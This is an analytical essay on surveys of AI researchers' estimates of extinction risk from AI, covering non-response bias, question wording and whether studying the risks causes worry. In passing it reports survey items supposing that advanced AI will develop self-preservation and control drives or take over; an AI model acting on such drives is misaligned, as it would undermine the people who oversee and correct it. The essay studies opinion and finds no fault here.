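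Few respondents could have dropped out after that point in 2023, since 95% finished the survey. Dropout could have skewed the 2022 results more. Grace and colleagues report in the journal version of their paper that 73% of the 738 people who started that survey reached the end. Only 559 answered the general question about good and bad outcomes, and 48% of those gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Depending on how the other 179 would have answered, the figure for all 738 would be between 36% and 61%. Many of the 179 may have tired of estimating dates for dozens of technical milestones, but some may have left because they disliked where the questions were heading.

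Other people refused the survey outright. Thomas Dietterich objected, among other things, that several questions told respondents to assume machines will one day be better than humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Someone who had read the published questions from an earlier wave could refuse for that reason before opening the new survey. In 2024 Grace's team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two said they declined partly to avoid the effects they expected such research to have, including advocacy for slowing AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

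Twelve people who chose to explain why they hadn't answered a survey are a very poor sample. But if two in 12, or a sixth, of the 15,681 non-respondents in 2023 had stayed away because of such opinions, all of them were unconcerned, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the actual share would be 33% instead of 38%. A tenth would give 35%, and Grace thinks even that is unlikely. It would take thousands of refusals like Dietterich's to change the result much.

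Grace expects AI safety researchers, by contrast, to be over-represented. A few wrote to her to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. She puts safety researchers at no more than 10.3% of respondents, the share who had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Most safety researchers would presumably say this of themselves. If all of those respondents are concerned and none belongs in the sample, removing them lowers the 38% figure to 31%. The true effect must be smaller, because some of them are sceptics and others would appear in any fair sample.

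Even if we remove all of those respondents and add a sixth of non-respondents as unconcerned, about 27% of researchers still come out as concerned, which corresponds to an r of 1.7. Both assumptions are harsh.

However, neither adjustment covers a milder kind of selection. Researchers who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to open an email about "the future of AI progress" than those who think of it as ordinary software, regardless of what they have heard about extinction. The first group is also more likely to think AI could do enormous harm. This selection can occur even if nobody in the first group is a safety researcher and nobody in the second objects to the survey. The groups may differ only slightly in how interesting they find the email, and counting drop-outs or refusals would not detect that difference.

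In Grace's survey, respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall. Looking only at this group leaves out the keenest respondents, who may have been too eager to reply, but it doesn't account for unconcerned people who never opened the email. Respondents who had thought little about the subject may also differ from researchers who had also thought little about it but didn't reply.

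Her evidence about the organisers' reputation has a similar gap. In 2022 she sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group well known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. Each logo brought a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders, and she saw no sensible pattern across affiliations either. She was trying to raise the response rate rather than run a careful experiment, so she changed other things as well. Even a careful experiment on response rates would show only how many people replied. If a logo attracts some worried researchers and puts off as many sceptical ones, the total stays the same while the average opinion changes. Checking this would mean comparing the answers given under each logo.

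The history of the survey series supports her view better. AI Impacts was almost unknown in 2016, the year of the first survey, and few invitees can have recognised it. Respondents that year also gave extremely bad outcomes a median chance of 5%, and the response rate was somewhat higher than in 2023. If recognition drew worried people to the survey, concern should have grown as the organisers became better known, but the median has stayed at 5%.

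### Christiano's calculation

Christiano's example of a threefold difference in response rates came in his reply to lilly, and it took the observed share as 40%. By his estimate, about 20% of researchers would then really be concerned. The inverse formula gives a slightly lower figure:

p = 0.4 / (0.4 + 3 × 0.6) = 0.18

If concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, an overall response rate of 15% would mean that 33% of them replied and 11% of the rest. Christiano expects the two groups' response rates to differ by a factor of no more than about 1.5 in either direction. The actual share of concerned researchers would be 31% if they were 1.5 times as likely to reply as the others, and 50% if the others were 1.5 times as likely to reply as they were.

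Christiano adds that even a twofold effect would create a serious "piranha problem". Statisticians use this term for the observation that one outcome can't easily have many strong, independent influences, just as many piranhas can't share a tank without eating one another. Dozens of things affect whether somebody answers an email, such as workload, spam filters, money and mood. If a person's opinion about a subject the email never mentions could double the chance of a reply, many other opinions and habits should have effects of the same size, and response rates would vary far more than they do. This is an argument from experience, and Christiano says he hasn't seen research that would settle the size of the effect.

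His figure of 1.5 comes from the demographic gaps, which he took to be the largest differences observed in this survey. The gap between universities and industry is probably a little larger. The team's 61% compares industry staff with all invitees, including academics. If a quarter of the invitees worked in industry, academics must have replied about 1.9 times as often as industry staff. An opinion gap of the same size would put the actual share at 26%. Still, the demographic gaps seem more likely to overstate the effect of opinion than to understate it, because a demanding job affects the time available for surveys and a view about extinction has no such obvious effect.

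The formula also applies to other thresholds. The table uses the 58% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, Christiano's rounded figure of 40% for a 10% chance, and the one in ten who gave at least a 25% chance.

| Response ratio r | Actual share giving at least 5% | Actual share giving at least 10% | Actual share giving at least 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 18% | 4% |
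| 1.5 | 48% | 31% | 7% |
| 1 (no bias) | 58% | 40% | 10% |
| 1/1.5 | 67% | 50% | 14% |

Using a single r for all three columns is a simplification, because a researcher who gives catastrophe a 30% chance probably has more reason to reply than one who gives it 6%. People often summarise the survey as showing that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster. An r of only 1.4, which is within Christiano's own range, is enough to bring the 58% in the first column down to half, so that summary could be false. The same bias would still leave nearly a third of researchers giving at least a 10% chance, which is far more than a small vocal group.

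If only a tenth of researchers truly met the 10% threshold, rather than the observed 38%, r would have to be about 5.5. More than half of concerned researchers would have had to answer the email, compared with one in ten of the others. That is very hard to believe, given the vague invitation, $50 payment and nine-day deadline.

### Two misreadings of the 2022 figures

Much of the public argument about non-response has concerned the 2022 survey, and two mistakes about it keep the argument confused.

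The 2022 survey had a 17% response rate, but readers could mistake it for 4%. The team wrote to roughly 4,300 people, and 162 of them, or 4%, answered the question about human inability to control AI. Only a random subset of respondents saw that question.

The other mistake is the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. It may come from either of two results in the 2022 survey. In one, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and in the other, 81 of 162 respondents gave at least that chance in answer to the question about control. Neither figure corrects for people who didn't reply. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book Soares co-wrote, avoids this error by attributing the 48% to "respondents", but it gives the number surveyed as 738 when 559 people answered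 the question. It also uses the 2022 figure, although the share for the same question in 2023 was 38%, from a sample almost five times as large.

In the 2023 results, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. Only the question about control, at 51%, supports the claim that half of them did. If those researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as the others (r = 1.5), the corrected share would be 41%. The share among all researchers in the field is probably somewhat lower than among respondents.

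The fall from 48% to 38% between the two surveys may be due more to what people read just before the general question than to who responded, since the 2023 team had rearranged the questions. The team also paid everyone, contacted researchers from more venues and had far fewer people drop out, which could have changed who responded. But a more sceptical group should also have given lower answers to the more direct questions, and those answers barely changed. When asked simply about future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, respondents gave a mean answer of 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. For the question about control, the means were 20.5% and 19.4%, and the medians were identical in both years.

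A separate survey suggests that the median can vary even when the people invited are similar. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022, and 524 (20%) took part. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in both the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys. The difference could reflect the year, the wording or the people who chose to answer, and the response rates were too similar to show which.

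### The unpublished 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and the results could show whether the pattern has lasted, but they have taken far longer to appear than earlier ones. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave preliminary findings one day after that year's survey closed, and the 2023 paper appeared within three months. In July 2025, Chalk asked a forum for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (Chalk, 2025), and Grace replied that they should be out soon. In the AI Impacts FAQ published on 31 October 2025, Grace still described the results as "coming soon".

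The 2024 survey results had not appeared by late March 2026. The betting site Manifold has a market, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), on whether the median respondent in the next survey will put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 5%. The market's creator said in March 2026 that the deadline would move so that the 2024 results could decide it. Bettors put the chance of a median above 5% at 69%. Few people have traded in this market, and their bets reflect what they expect researchers to say, so the price can't replace the survey results.

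The 2024 team collected explanations from non-respondents and checked the written comments for signs that people recognised the organisers. Only four respondents mentioned Grace's first name, and two of them said they were familiar with her. The delayed full results would show whether concern changed after another year of heavy press coverage, but a fourth survey with the same method would still lack the opinions of people who didn't answer.

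### How to find out

The only direct remedy is to ask the people who didn't reply. Grace suggests in the FAQ that her team could pay some respondents much more than $50 and measure the effect, and Christiano agrees with lilly that surveying a smaller group with better pay would be a good way to estimate non-response bias. Money alone might not be enough, given what Grace reports about the $100 offer. The important thing is to pursue a small random sample of the people who didn't reply until most of them have answered.

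In a new wave, the team could pick 400 non-respondents at random as soon as the main survey closed and contact each one personally, by telephone or through a colleague. It could ask for two minutes instead of 16, with only the extinction question and perhaps one about why the person hadn't replied. The team would have to keep the topic out of the first approach, as in the original invitation, or the follow-up would have a selection problem too. If 320 of the 400 answered, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The 80 missing answers would leave a worst-case range for non-respondents 20 points wide, compared with 100 points now.

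The estimate for the whole field would then be a weighted average, with 15% of the weight on the original respondents and 85% on the people in the follow-up. If 38% of the original respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, as in 2023, the share of non-respondents who do so should be about 38% with no selection, 27% with an r of 1.5 (the upper end of Christiano's range), and 13% with an r of 3. A follow-up of this size could distinguish these three cases. At $200 for each completed answer, the payments would total $64,000, less than half of what the 2023 team offered its respondents.

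## How much depends on the question asked

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while only 3.4% of the written answers in the UCL survey named existential risk as the main worry. Both teams contacted people who publish AI papers, but they asked different questions, so the gap does not necessarily mean that one sample was biased.

If the two questions measured the same opinion, response bias would have to make the odds of a respondent being concerned 17 times higher in the AI Impacts survey than in the UCL one. If the response ratio r were 1.5 for AI Impacts, meaning that concerned researchers were 1.5 times as likely as others to answer, the most that Christiano thinks plausible, then r would have to be about one-twelfth for UCL. A survey invitation is unlikely to put worried people off that strongly, so most of the gap must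 come from the questions.

### What the UCL team did

O'Donovan and colleagues picked 99,516 people at random from their list of arXiv authors and sent each an invitation and up to two reminders. The survey was unpaid and ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Of the 4,260 respondents whose answers they analysed, about 71% had a PhD and 95% said their job mostly or somewhat involved AI. A quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States and 11% in Britain. Only 8% worked in China, perhaps partly because the questionnaire was in English.

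To compare researchers with the public, the team borrowed several questions from surveys of British adults. According to Tech Brew, 54% of the researchers said AI had more benefits than risks, 33% said the two were roughly equal, and 9% said the risks were greater. Among the British public, 28% had said the risks were greater.

The 9% understates how many researchers take the risks seriously. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's first report on the survey, lists among its main findings that researchers think it is more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. Many of those who expect AI to do more good than harm evidently still want the harm discussed.

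The open question about respondents' greatest worry drew 3,718 written answers. The team tried sorting them with software, found the results unhelpful, and sorted them by hand instead. One researcher sorted the first tenth into 65 categories. The team revised these to 51 and applied them to the rest, giving each answer up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of this work, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

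Malicious use ranked first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people, but several related categories also include worries about advanced AI.

| Category | Share of answers | What one respondent in the category wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests |
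| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI taking over and human extinction |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI, which the respondent called the most interesting worry |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI arriving before we have made it safe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans eventually losing power as AI systems become more capable |

### A response rate of 7.6% or 4%

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace puts it at 4% and contrasts it with 15% for her own survey. The 7.6% and 4% figures are both correct because they count different things. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the questionnaire and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team then set aside 1,058 finished questionnaires, leaving 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited.

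Grace counts the loss of a fifth of the completed questionnaires as a weakness. According to the 2026 paper, the team kept only people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. People may overlook a consent box for many reasons, and it is hard to see why worried researchers would overlook it more or less often than others.

Grace's comparison also makes the gap between the surveys look larger than it is. Her 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, so the closest UCL figure is the 7.6% who started. About 14% of the people she contacted reached the last question, against 5.3% for UCL. She also excluded addresses that failed, whereas the UCL team divided by every address it wrote to. If 8% of the UCL addresses had failed, as hers did, the 7.6% would rise to 8.3%. Her response rate was therefore two to three times UCL's, rather than nearly four times.

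O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL offered no payment to attract researchers who had no interest in the subject. They assume some self-selection, since people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly, but they don't say how it skewed their results. Much of their questionnaire concerned responsibility and the public's role in AI, which may have appealed to researchers who already think about the technology's present effects on society. If so, the survey would understate the share of researchers whose main worry is extinction. Unlike Grace's team, they did not compare respondents with non-respondents, so this remains a guess.

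### How one person can fit both results

Grace's team asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything. A researcher might give 25% to extremely good, 40% to good, 15% to neutral, 10% to bad and 10% to extremely bad. She would then belong to both the 38% who see at least a 10% chance of something like extinction and the 68% who think good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

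A few months later she receives the UCL questionnaire and again answers honestly. She says that AI has more benefits than risks, which is consistent with her earlier answer. Asked for the one thing that worries her most, she writes "fake videos", because she sees a new one every week. The coders file this under misinformation, so she is counted among the 96.6% who did not name existential risk.

If the field had 1,000 such researchers and both surveys were accurate, 380 would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and 34 would name existential risk as their main worry. The two results can both be true if about one in eleven of the 380 ranks existential risk first.

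The other ten can believe in a 10% chance of everyone dying without writing "extinction", because people don't rank their worries by expected loss. Some readers will object that a 10% chance is an expected loss of some 800 million lives, which makes fake videos look trivial, so most of the 380 can't believe in the 10%. But a heavy smoker may accept at least a 10% chance of lung cancer and still worry most about next month's rent. People tend to worry about things that are happening now or that they can do something about, while Grace's question concerned the long run, after the arrival of machines that her respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance of existing by 2047. The objection does show that the 38% can't be read as the share of researchers who are preoccupied with extinction.

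### What a single-worry question hides

The UCL survey shows how much the open question lowers the figure for any one worry. The team asked respondents to write down their greatest worry, and also to tick as many items as they liked on a list of ways AI could harm people's lives. On the list, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, but only 8.8% of the written answers mentioned it. About 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent, and 4.0% of the written answers concerned privacy.

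The 8.8% does not show that nine in ten AI researchers are relaxed about misinformation. Yet Karanam uses the 3.4% to answer "Our survey suggests not" to the question in the article's title, whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat. If the open question had reduced mentions of existential risk by the same factor as mentions of misinformation, about 30% of respondents would have ticked it on a list. This is only an illustration, because the factor was nearly twice as large for personal data and could be smaller for a worry that people feel strongly.

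The AI Impacts survey includes a similar question about misinformation, which allows a rough comparison of the two samples. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of 11 AI-related scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. This is close to the 77% who ticked it in the UCL survey, so the two samples gave similar answers to comparable questions.

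How common a worry appears in the UCL results also depends on how finely the coders divided it. O'Donovan and colleagues combine four categories (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) and report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one. In the table above, the categories for extinction, disempowerment, control and advanced AI, leaving out safety, add up to 10.4%. Some answers fall into more than one of these, so the share mentioning at least one is between 4.0% and 10.4%. The four "use" categories add up to 26.8%, so overlap reduced that total by about 7%. If the overlap is similar for the other four, between 9% and 10% of answers would mention at least one of them, which would rank the group close to malicious use at the top of the list.

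That grouping is too broad, since someone worried that a bank's lending software is out of line with its customers' interests isn't thinking about extinction. But keeping the categories apart is too strict, because the respondent who feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" counts under disempowerment, while Grace's team treats permanent and severe disempowerment as equivalent to extinction. Karanam says the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and notes that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

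The open question has the advantage of not suggesting extinction to respondents. Those 126 people thought of it themselves and ranked it above everything else, so their share is a good minimum for how many respondents are worried about it but a poor estimate of the total.

### What a probability question suggests

The AI Impacts questionnaire described extinction and included a space for its probability, so respondents did not have to think of the risk themselves. Even a researcher who had never considered it had to enter a number, and a zero would have meant ruling extinction out completely. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as forecasters, and they think doing so also hides researchers' uncertainty and diversity.

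The answers varied widely, which makes the complaint about diversity hard to sustain. On the most general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was more than three times the median because many respondents gave figures far above the median. Grace also points out that half of the respondents read about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up, so the survey did not steer everyone straight to it.

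The complaint about forecasting is stronger. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. But the median answer was 10% when the question named human inability to control AI and 5% when it asked about AI in general, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%. Between randomly assigned groups, chance would rarely produce a gap in the means this large. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

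Results ranged from 38% to 51% across the four versions of the question. For selection alone to produce that difference, concerned researchers would have to be 1.7 times as likely to reply as others, which is more than Christiano's upper limit. A few words in the question can therefore change the result as much as any plausible bias in who answers it.

The respondents' forecasts of AI progress were even more sensitive to the wording of the question. Grace's team asked some people for the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others for the chance that this would happen by a given year. The first group's combined answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the 50% point from 2047 to 2116, although an occupation is little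 more than a set of tasks.

The most extreme example concerns the public. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI in two ways. In one version, people first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower among those who had seen the examples. A drop of six full orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in 20 million.

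If AI researchers reacted the same way, hardly any of them would give extinction a 10% chance after reading about lightning. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they would react this way. A researcher who thinks the risk is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to see as clumsy attempts to write a tiny number. She knows of only one study that has found the effect. If it were common, she would expect people to lower their estimates sharply as they thought more about the subject, but her respondents who had thought a lot about it gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

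Her argument about whole numbers applies to people who have an estimate in mind and round it badly, but not to people who have no estimate until someone asks. Those people may take their idea of a reasonable answer from whatever is on the page. A box marked "%" suggests numbers between 1 and 100, while an example about lightning suggests numbers in the hundreds of thousands. The lightning version is no more neutral, since statisticians can count deaths from lightning every year but have no such count for extinctions. As Grace describes it, Karger's version changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the estimates.

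Grace also accepts that nobody knows exactly which outcomes respondents had in mind. Her team widened the question beyond literal extinction to include permanent disempowerment. Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments, and she suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small share of the probability. The 38% is best read as the share of respondents who, when asked directly, put the chance of some civilisation-scale disaster at 10% or more.

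### Surveys that measure something else

The UCL paper also discusses surveys of AI experts by three other groups. Each survey found large majorities or clear patterns, but none measured concern about existential risk.

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists (a response rate of about 8%) and grouped them by their pattern of answers about risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, at 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. The researchers called this group ambivalent, and only 21% of the public belonged to it. Positive views were held by 21% of the scientists and 4% of the public. A question that asks whether benefits exceed risks, like the one in the UCL survey, can't identify ambivalent people, because they have to pick one or call them equal. Many of Grace's respondents were ambivalent too, since 64% gave both extremely good and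 extremely bad outcomes some chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, received survey responses from 475 members. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. Neither result shows much about how worried the respondents were. A researcher who doubts that scaling will produce AGI may still expect another method to do so. And a researcher afraid of extinction would prefer an acceptable level of risk for the same reason as one afraid of biased hiring software.

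The 1,013 AI experts the Pew Research Center surveyed were more optimistic about AI than the American public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Experts could want regulation because of fears about privacy, jobs or human survival, so neither that wish nor their optimism shows whether they worry about extinction.

Even the familiar 10% threshold can refer to outcomes much less severe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which panellists answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's results. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But the examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. A reader who remembers only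 that experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophe could easily mistake this for a result about extinction.

Changes in wording also make trends hard to follow. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Three years of rapid progress may well have changed many minds, but the difference between these results doesn't measure how much, because the 2023 question asked about optimism rather than what should happen and did not offer stopping as a choice.

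One survey can support opposite headlines. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of those asked thought that concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Asked about the problem that an advanced AI might deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. Most, however, did not think it more valuable to work on that problem today than on others in AI.

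### Putting both questions to the same people

AI Impacts also ran its survey in 2024, the same year as the UCL survey, and has now published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Because both surveys ran in the same year, the passage of time can't explain differences between their results. But they still differ in sampling frame, payment and wording, and only a survey that holds the sampling frame and payment constant can isolate the effect of wording.

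The simplest design would put both questions to one random sample. A team could draw authors from a single list, describe the topic as vaguely as Grace did, and pay everyone who replied. The open question about the greatest worry would have to come first, because reading a scenario in the probability question could influence the answer. A second box would invite respondents to add any other worries. For the probability question, the team could give a random half of the sample a percentage box and the other half Karger's lightning example with a "1 in X" answer. This would show whether Karger's result holds for people who work with probabilities every day.

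Suppose 2,000 researchers replied and both headline results held. About 760 would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and 68 would name existential risk as their main worry. It would then matter how many of the 760 mentioned existential risk anywhere on the first page. If several hundred put it in the second box, the UCL question missed a common worry. If almost none did, even with space to list all their worries, the 10% would look like a figure researchers give when asked but rarely think about otherwise.

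The team could also test whether reading about extinction makes people more likely to name it as their main worry, by giving a further 2,000 people the probability question before the open one. With groups this large, even a rise from 3.4% to 6% would be too big to attribute to chance. The respondents might still be more or less worried than the researchers who ignored the email, which would affect every figure. But differences in who replied could no longer explain the gap between the answers to the two questions, because the same people would answer both.

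## Does study cause worry, or worry lead to study?

People who specialise in the risks of AI do much of the public talking about them, and they are more worried than most AI researchers. If studying the risks made them worried, their opinions give some idea of what their colleagues would think after studying the risks too. Their opinions are much weaker evidence of that if they chose the subject because they were already worried. Both can happen at once, so it matters how much each contributes to the difference.

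### How much thought researchers had given the subject

Grace and colleagues report that 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Among the 621 who answered "a little" or "very little", 34% did.

Grace and colleagues warn that study could lead to worry, or worry to study. Thinking about a subject presumably improves a person's forecasts, but people may also think about it a lot because it worries them.

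The 71% has a more basic problem, which is that it conflicts with other figures in the same paper.

| Result | Had thought little | Had thought a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
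| Median chance of extinction or disempowerment, asked directly | 5% | 9% |

If 71% of a group give an outcome more than a 10% chance, the group's median must be above 10%, but the paper reports a median of 5%. Both shares for extremely good outcomes also conflict with their medians. The 71% doesn't fit the survey's overall result either. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question, 38%, or about 1,020, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The table's percentages imply that its two groups account for about 1,000 of them, which leaves only about 20 among the other 970 respondents. These respondents had presumably given the subject a moderate amount of thought, so their share should fall between the two groups' shares.

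The published shares therefore probably contain an error, so the contrast between 71% and 34% is unreliable. The medians in the last row are more reliable. They also show more worry among people who had thought more, but the gap is smaller, at 9% against 5%.

### Knowing the vocabulary

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field measured familiarity by asking about specific ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies (about 10%). Most invitees were NeurIPS authors. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

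Respondents rated how well they knew several terms from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals are. Only 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match these detailed results.)

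The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety terms. Field asked about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not having read the research, since 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

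The link between knowledge and worry in Field's survey is weak, and the way Field recruited people could have produced much of it. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. About ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from an AI safety fellowship. They averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Only about 23 respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and the safety researchers could be nearly half of them. Few people would apply for an AI safety fellowship without already being concerned, and hardly anyone could finish one without learning the vocabulary.

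People can also agree with an idea without knowing the term for it. About 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Instrumental convergence predicts something close to this, but only 37% knew even a little about the term.

The results also fit the opposite explanation. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could say that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work. Field's correlations can't rule out either explanation.

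### People who made the risks their job

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median when Grace's team asked AI researchers in 2023 about extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years. The summit's question covered every cause, which explains some of the gap. One attendee was thinking mainly of nuclear war.

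Selection alone could explain the rest. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. If such people were nine times as likely as other researchers to attend a meeting like this one, they would make up half the attendees, even if none of them had changed their mind. That ratio would be large for a survey about "the future of AI progress" but seems ordinary for a conference about preventing human extinction. The organisers acknowledged that their respondents had probably already decided that the risks deserved dedicated work.

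The attendees' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and a quarter were about 14% or lower. These people know the arguments as well as anyone, so studying the arguments evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same estimate.

Someone's earlier beliefs about AGI could also lead them both to study the risks and to worry about them. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Researchers who expect AGI have more reason to read about its dangers and to fear them than those who think it will never arrive.

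However, expecting AGI doesn't make someone a pessimist. Researchers who thought it was inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and about 95% of them named some other worry.

### Who becomes an AI researcher

Selection also happens before researchers choose a specialism, and at that stage it probably favours optimists. People tend to enter a field because they think it useful or exciting, and those who think AI is dangerous or pointless are more likely to do something else.

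In two surveys, AI researchers were less negative about AI than the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers in the UCL survey said AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. In the study by Bao, Calice and Brossard, 9.5% of AI scientists were sceptical, meaning they saw high risks and low benefits, compared with 25.3% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues note that earlier surveys on other new technologies also found that the public saw higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did.

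These comparisons can't show that selection is the cause. Researchers may have become more positive after seeing what AI can do, or because their salaries depend on it. None of the surveys asked what researchers thought before they joined.

If selection at entry is strong, it lowers the actual share of concerned researchers as well as the visible one. Suppose 30% of the graduates who could enter AI are concerned about existential risk, and they are half as likely as the others to enter it. About 18% of new researchers will then be concerned. A survey that everyone answered would correctly report 18% for AI researchers, but that figure would understate concern among people with the relevant training because it leaves out the graduates who stayed away. Researchers who become alarmed and leave the field have a similar effect, because they stop publishing and eventually drop off the lists that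 survey teams use.

Worry also brings some people into the field, including those who train to do safety research. A belief that AI will be extremely powerful could attract both hopeful and fearful people. Selection at entry may therefore make researchers more positive about AI in general without making them much less worried about extinction.

Long experience in the field doesn't seem to increase worry. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 54% of respondents with at least five years in their current area gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with at least 20 years. The difference may have more to do with when people joined than with how long they stayed. People who chose AI in 2003, when it was a much less promising subject than in 2020, may have had more modest expectations of it from the start.

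### What happens when people hear the arguments

Researchers can separate cause from selection by giving people arguments and recording what they think afterwards, but not by comparing people who differ in knowledge. Field's survey included a small experiment of this kind. Respondents rated nine statements about AI risk, read a short passage chosen at random from four, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI might not do what people want. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

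Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes. One respondent dismissed the passage as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

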